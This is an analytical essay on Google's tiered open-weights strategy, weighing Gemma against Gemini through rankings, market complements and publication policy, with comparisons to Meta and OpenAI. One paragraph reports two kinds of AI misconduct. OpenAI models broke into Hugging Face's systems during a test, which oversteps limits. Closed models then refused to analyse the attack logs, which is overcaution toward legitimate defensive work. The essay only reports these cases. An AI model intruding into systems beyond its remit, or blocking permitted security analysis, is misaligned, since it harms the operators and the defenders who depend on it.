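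In July 2026, Hassabis proposed the same tests for everyone. Axios reported that he wanted a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. Labs would at first submit their frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, developers could deploy a model in the United States only if it passed, whether it was open or closed, American or foreign. Google would then no longer be holding back alone. But a foreign lab could still ignore the American rule and post its weights, so preventing that would require China's cooperation.

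The risk of misuse also doesn't explain why Google keeps its old models closed. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, does far better than Gemini 1.5 Pro on graduate-level science questions. The older model may still know more obscure facts, but publishing it would probably add little danger. A shortage of computing power doesn't explain the decision either, since the model already exists. Google might want to protect trade secrets in the model's design, or avoid the work and legal risk of a release. It has not publicly given any of these reasons.

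### A Western alternative

In the April interview, Hassabis called Chinese open models excellent and said they were in the lead. He thought it was important to have "Western stacks", meaning open models and the tools around them from Western developers, but did not explain why. Three months later, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a serious cyberattack and preserve the American lead, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*.

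The industry replied with an open letter on 24 July. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta and Microsoft but not Google. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. By 3 August, the copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had been signed by more than 270 organisations.

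The signatories urged the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models, saying these models made AI cheaper and kept customers from depending on one supplier. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. An incident that July supported this argument. OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, during a test, and commercial closed models refused to analyse the logs of the attack. Hugging Face used open models on its own machines instead, Axios reported.

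Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, he opposed a ban but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he said a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He wanted safety tests to settle such questions before release. The Hugging Face case is good evidence about analysing a cyberattack, but it isn't evidence against his point about biology.

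Hassabis backed the letter on X on 25 July. He called a "strong and secure open ecosystem" important for everyone to benefit from AI, according to Benzinga's *Demis Hassabis Backs Jensen Huang's AI Vision* (2026), and added that responsible standards should apply to both open and closed models. Signing committed Google to very little. The signatories did not promise to publish anything, and they recommended saving frontier-scale models for the hardest problems and using efficient, specialised ones everywhere else, which is compatible with selling Gemini and giving away Gemma.

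The wish for a Western alternative helps explain why Google publishes the 26B and 31B models, which are more useful to businesses than a phone model. But that wish conflicts with the limit on size, since the open models that the Gemma Team listed above Gemma 4 31B were all far larger. Hassabis claimed only that Gemma was very competitive *for its sizes*, and a company determined to take the lead from Chinese labs would probably have to publish a much larger model.

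### Giving away a model to sell computing

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. A model's weights and the computers that run them are complements, so a company that rents out computers can gain by giving weights away.

A hypothetical company earns $6 million a year in profit by selling access to a small model. It publishes the weights, and those sales end. Users then spend $100 million a year on computing to run the model, including $25 million on the company's own cloud. If 30% of that $25 million is profit, the company earns $7.5 million and comes out $1.5 million ahead. But some of these cloud customers would have rented its computers anyway to run another company's open model. If they account for half of the $25 million, the release adds only $3.75 million in profit and leaves the company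 $2.25 million worse off.

If the company's largest model made a profit of $600 million a year, publishing it would have to bring in $2 billion a year of new cloud revenue, at the same 30% margin, to replace that profit, and rival clouds could offer the same model. The company would do better to give away the small model and keep selling the large one. This reason explains both choices more easily than the others do.

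Google does have complements to sell. Seroter's announcement of Gemma 4 on Google Cloud listed several paid ways to run and fine-tune it, including on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. He also offered it on Google's Sovereign Cloud, for governments and companies that must keep their data within certain borders or off the public internet. Some of these customers could not send their data to an ordinary online service, so Google may lose few Gemini sales by giving them Gemma for free. Google can also benefit through Android, because better models for phones make its phones and apps more useful. This is close to the 2023 memo's argument that the owner of an ecosystem profits from other people's work on it.

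Google has openly stated part of its reasoning. It wrote of the first Gemma, and repeated in its Gemma 4 announcement, that open technology is "good for our company". It has not said that it keeps Gemma small to protect Gemini's sales. That is an inference, based mostly on how other companies behave. Axios argued that how a company makes money helps predict its view of open models, with sellers of chips and other infrastructure in favour and sellers of closed models more sceptical. Forlini thought that everyone opposing the ban, including Nvidia, Replit and OpenAI, had a business interest in doing so. Google sells both infrastructure and closed models, so it has business reasons to open models and to keep them closed, and tiered release serves both interests.

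### What the download counts measure

If Gemma is meant to draw in developers, downloads are the obvious sign of success. Google counted more than 400 million by the launch of Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* on 20 August that the total had passed one billion. Downloads averaged about half a million a day over the first two years and more than four million a day after the Gemma 4 launch. In July, Hassabis gave a figure of more than 300 million, which makes sense if he was counting Gemma 4 alone.

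Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use Gemma. A company's servers may download the same model every time they start up, a single developer may try several sizes and compressed versions, and many people never use the model they download. But one downloaded copy can serve thousands of people through an app. Google's total also leaves out the Gemma models built into Android and Chrome, according to The Next Web's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads*.

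Farabet and Lacombe wrote that what people build with the models matters far more than the count. In both April and August, Google said developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions, though it may have reused a round number. None of these figures measures how many people run Gemma on Google's cloud instead of a competitor's or their own machines, and the commercial case for giving it away depends heavily on that.

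## Testing the claim that labs open their models only to catch up

No known author has defended the whole catch-up thesis at length, though several have argued for parts of it. In an early example, a 2023 memo, Luke Sernau wanted Google to publish small models because he thought it was losing. State of AI, a review of the field, addresses the other half of the thesis, suggesting that keeping frontier weights closed may protect a lead. It adds that closed labs may lose developers and foreign markets to open models built elsewhere, which gives even a leader a reason to publish something. Krywko reported that the shortage of chips, which gave Moonshot a reason to open its models, does not fully explain why Chinese labs publish weights.

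The labs give other explanations. Hassabis cited computing power, models on phones and the need for Western open models. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Neither man mentioned his company's rank, but few companies would say publicly that they release open models because they are behind.

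### Three versions of the thesis

The strictest version of the claim is that a lab stops releasing open weights once it takes the lead. This *stopping claim* is false if a lab leads and still releases them.

Under a weaker version of the claim, a leading lab may still open some of its models, but never the ones that give it its lead. This *best-model claim* is false only if a lab opens a model that is ahead of its competitors.

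The loosest version, the *segment claim*, is that a lab opens models in any part of the market where it trails, even if it leads elsewhere. For example, Google could sell the best closed model and still give away small models because Meta or Alibaba was ahead in open ones.

### Google's rank at each release

Two rankings cover most of the period. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, ranks models by votes, and the Artificial Analysis index, or AA index, ranks them by test results. The table shows Gemma releases alongside Google's rank and includes the closed Gemini models that changed that rank.

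| Date | Release | Google's rank |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemma 1 | Behind OpenAI (Arena) |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 | Behind OpenAI (Arena) |
| 12 March 2025 | Gemma 3 | Behind xAI and OpenAI (Arena) |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, closed | First (Arena) |
| June 2025 | Gemma 3n, for phones | First (Arena) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, closed | First (AA index) |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, closed | First (AA index) |
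| 2 April 2026 | Gemma 4, with a freer licence | Between first and fourth (AA index) |
| 3 June 2026 | Gemma 4 12B | Fourth on 7 June (AA index) |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, closed | First (AA index) |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon, closed | Third (AA index) |
| Start of December 2026 | CellGemma | Third on 18 November (AA index) |

Google had been trying to catch up with OpenAI since late 2022, when it declared a "code red" in response to the launch of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). When the first Gemma came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo led the Arena and Meta's Llama 2 was the open model most developers built on. Experimental versions of Gemini topped the Arena for short periods later in 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place for longer, and in June 2025 Google announced that an updated version had kept the lead with 1470 points.

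Gemini 3 then outperformed all its rivals, according to Fortune, and this time OpenAI declared the code red. Google had lost the lead by about the turn of the year. On version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-5.2 had 50 points, Claude Opus 4.5 had 49 and Gemini 3 Pro had 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, regained first place by a wider margin, with 57 points to 53 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

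Google must have ranked between first and fourth on 2 April 2026, the day it released Gemma 4, though no known source gives its exact rank. By 7 June, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*, two Anthropic models and one OpenAI model had passed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Google had released nothing stronger in between.

### Did Google stop once it led?

Google kept releasing open models while its closed models led. In June 2025, it announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro still led the Arena and also published the weights of Gemma 3n. It released Gemma 4 about six weeks after Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took first place. Google also loosened the licence for Gemma 4, which it would have had no reason to do if it were preparing to end its open releases.

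A defender of the stopping claim can reply that Google never led for long enough to change its plans. Its rank fell from first in February 2026 to fourth in June and tenth in early September, when its best model was Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Fortune (2026) reported. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October and lost it within three weeks. A Gemma generation takes many months to prepare, and a lab that expects to fall behind again before the next one is ready gains little by cancelling it. This defence is fair, but it makes the claim much less useful. If a lead must last for years to affect a lab's policy, hardly any lab has had such a lead since Google began releasing Gemma.

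Some of the leads were also very small. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Carbon 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5. Carbon came first on four of the nine tests but trailed in coding and office work, and only selected users could try it. When Artificial Analysis compared it with Gemini 4 Neon three weeks later, Carbon's score was 60, a change as large as its original lead.

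The choice of tests matters even more. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53 points. Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index on 27 October, the day before Carbon's launch. On this version, Argon scored 50, while Astra scored 57 according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026). The tie became a seven-point gap mostly because the tests had changed. Version 5 was evidently not tilted towards Google, but a one-point lead on any version is too small to show that a lab is ahead in general.

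Observers disagreed about Google's standing as well. Before Gemini 4, SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its odds of producing the best model again had "dropped to zero". Carbon proved that forecast wrong. But in mid-October, Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) still put Gemini in a second tier with Elon Musk's xAI, below OpenAI and Anthropic. By 18 November Google was third, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), with Neon scoring 61 points, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

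Google released no general-purpose Gemma model during Carbon's three weeks in first place. It had also released none since June, though it was behind for most of that time. CellGemma came out after Google had lost first place again. The October lead is therefore almost no evidence for or against the claim that labs stop opening their models once they lead. The evidence against that claim comes from Gemma 3n and Gemma 4.

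### Did Google ever open a leading model?

Google has never published the weights of a Gemini model, as the best-model claim predicts. But it also kept Gemini closed when it was behind. In early September 2026 its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was more than two months late, and Wang mocked the company on X, writing "gemini who?" If falling behind makes a lab open its models, Google had an obvious reason to open Gemini then. Instead, it waited until it had Argon and offered that to selected users as a closed model.

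Google kept Gemini closed while its rank moved between first and tenth within a year, so rank cannot decide that policy from month to month. Rank could still matter more generally, because a company that expects to return to the top, and earns money from its best model in the meantime, would keep that model closed throughout. This explanation of Google's policy is plausible, but it depends on the company's expectations and business, and hardly at all on its current rank.

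Concern about misuse would also lead a lab to keep its weights closed. According to 凤凰网, Google first gave Carbon to a small group of people who defend computer systems because it can find and repair security flaws on its own. Someone with the weights could use the same skill to attack. Safety and commercial advantage both favoured keeping Carbon closed, so its launch doesn't show which mattered more. Older models are more useful for telling the explanations apart, because neither safety nor the best-model claim explains why Google kept Gemini 1.5 Pro closed.

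Whether Gemma itself has ever been a leading model is less clear. In the Gemma Team's list of Arena results, only far larger open models ranked above Gemma 4 31B. By that measure, Google openly released a model that led its size class, so the best-model claim fails. But when Artificial Analysis tested Gemma 4 in April, Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.5 27B did as well or marginally better. The claim holds on that index, but only because Alibaba had a good model of about the same size.

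### Did Google open models where it trailed?

The segment claim fits the dates best. Google launched Gemma when Meta led in open models and continued it as Chinese labs overtook Meta. Lambert wrote that by October 2026, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one if two American companies had not released new models that week. Google therefore faced growing pressure in open models while Gemini sometimes led among closed ones. This could explain why Gemma continued after Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3, when it should have ended if the stopping claim were right.

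The need to catch up could also explain the freer licence. Lambert considers complicated licences an unnecessary risk for labs trying to win developers back, though he concedes that licences have not yet determined which models people adopt. Google may also have had a legal motive, though it has not said so. As Kitson noted in connection with Meta, the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties if they pose no systemic risk. A standard open-source licence like Apache 2.0 fits that exemption better than Google's old terms did.

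Almost any release can be made to fit the segment claim. A company that has published no open models trails in open models by definition, so its first release always looks like catching up. Testing the claim properly requires asking what else Google would have done if trailing led it to publish.

If Google opened its models only to catch up, it would probably have published one as large as the Chinese models that lead the field. It might also have used open weights to catch up in coding, where Artificial Analysis says Google has historically underperformed. In autumn 2026, Google instead competed in coding with two closed models, Carbon and Neon, running in its own coding tool, Antigravity. This partly worked, since Carbon came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Trailing in a segment may have encouraged Google to publish open models, but it evidently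 wasn't enough to make Google publish a large one or open its best coding models.

### Google DeepMind's research papers

Labs can also share what they know by publishing research. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

At the start of April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former researchers told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper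 was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers "for general use now". Google DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research, and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to the wider field.

The reply is compatible with the researchers' account, since a team can still publish even if it has to wait six months. It does not address their point about competition.

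The rules were already in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place, a week before the report appeared, so the report's timing doesn't suggest that Google closed up once it led. The Financial Times described the rules in the context of investors' worry that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI. On this account, Google published freely while it was ahead and became more secretive after it fell behind, the reverse of the catch-up thesis.

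A paper on a new training method, however, can help a competitor build a better flagship. The weights of a small model help outsiders build products without showing them how Google made the model, particularly since Google withholds the training data and the teacher models. So Google could sensibly publish more weights and fewer methods at the same time. The restrictions are the best available evidence that competition shapes what Google shares. They also support the idea behind the best-model claim, that a lab holds back whatever would most help its rivals.

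Secrecy may have made it harder for Google DeepMind to attract and keep researchers. Fortune (2026) reported figures in August from Zeki, a firm that tracks where AI researchers work. The lab was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, compared with roughly 12 before. Zeki's researchers thought that the publication rules might have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. The timing fits that explanation, but a quarter of those who left went to Anthropic, whose Claude models are all closed, so many of them probably did not leave mainly because they wanted more openness. Google's models were also falling behind in those months, which would have made people leave anyway.

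### Meta and OpenAI

Unlike Google, Meta changed its policy on opening its best models. It published the weights of its main Llama models from 2023 until Llama 4 in April 2025, then replaced Llama with a new family, Muse, whose strongest models it keeps closed. Meta appears to have made this change before it caught up, which counts against the catch-up thesis. Mark Zuckerberg said on 12 October 2026 that Muse Wonder "brings us to the frontier", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This implies that the earlier Muse Spark models, which Meta had launched closed, had not reached the frontier. Meta had also begun to sell access to its models, and Wonder went on sale through the same paid interface, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). That change of business may explain the change of policy better than Meta's rank does. Three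 days after Wonder, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of an 816-billion-parameter model. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2, and Meta had already released version 1.3. Meta thus ended up with tiered release, as Google had, but its top open model is 26 times the size of the largest Gemma, which shows that a company can sell a closed frontier model and still open much larger models than Google does.

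OpenAI stopped publishing language models and later started again, so its case helps test the stopping claim. It released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, then released no other language model's weights for almost six years, and it led the field for much of that time. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on 31 January 2025 that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, a remark quoted in Neuron Makers' *Open Versus Closed*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its open R1 model eleven days earlier. Tech Brew's *OpenAI is rethinking its open-weights strategy* (2025) reports that experts linked OpenAI's change of plan to growing competition from open models. That change led to gpt-oss, released on 5 August 2025 and covered in Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). State of AI places gpt-oss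 a tier below the frontier. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a closed model. The gap of almost six years fits the stopping claim, although OpenAI also gave safety as a reason for secrecy in those years. The return fits the segment claim, because when OpenAI published gpt-oss it had a stronger model ready to sell but no current open one. Google's record doesn't include a similar stop and return, since Google has published some small language model in every phase of the race.
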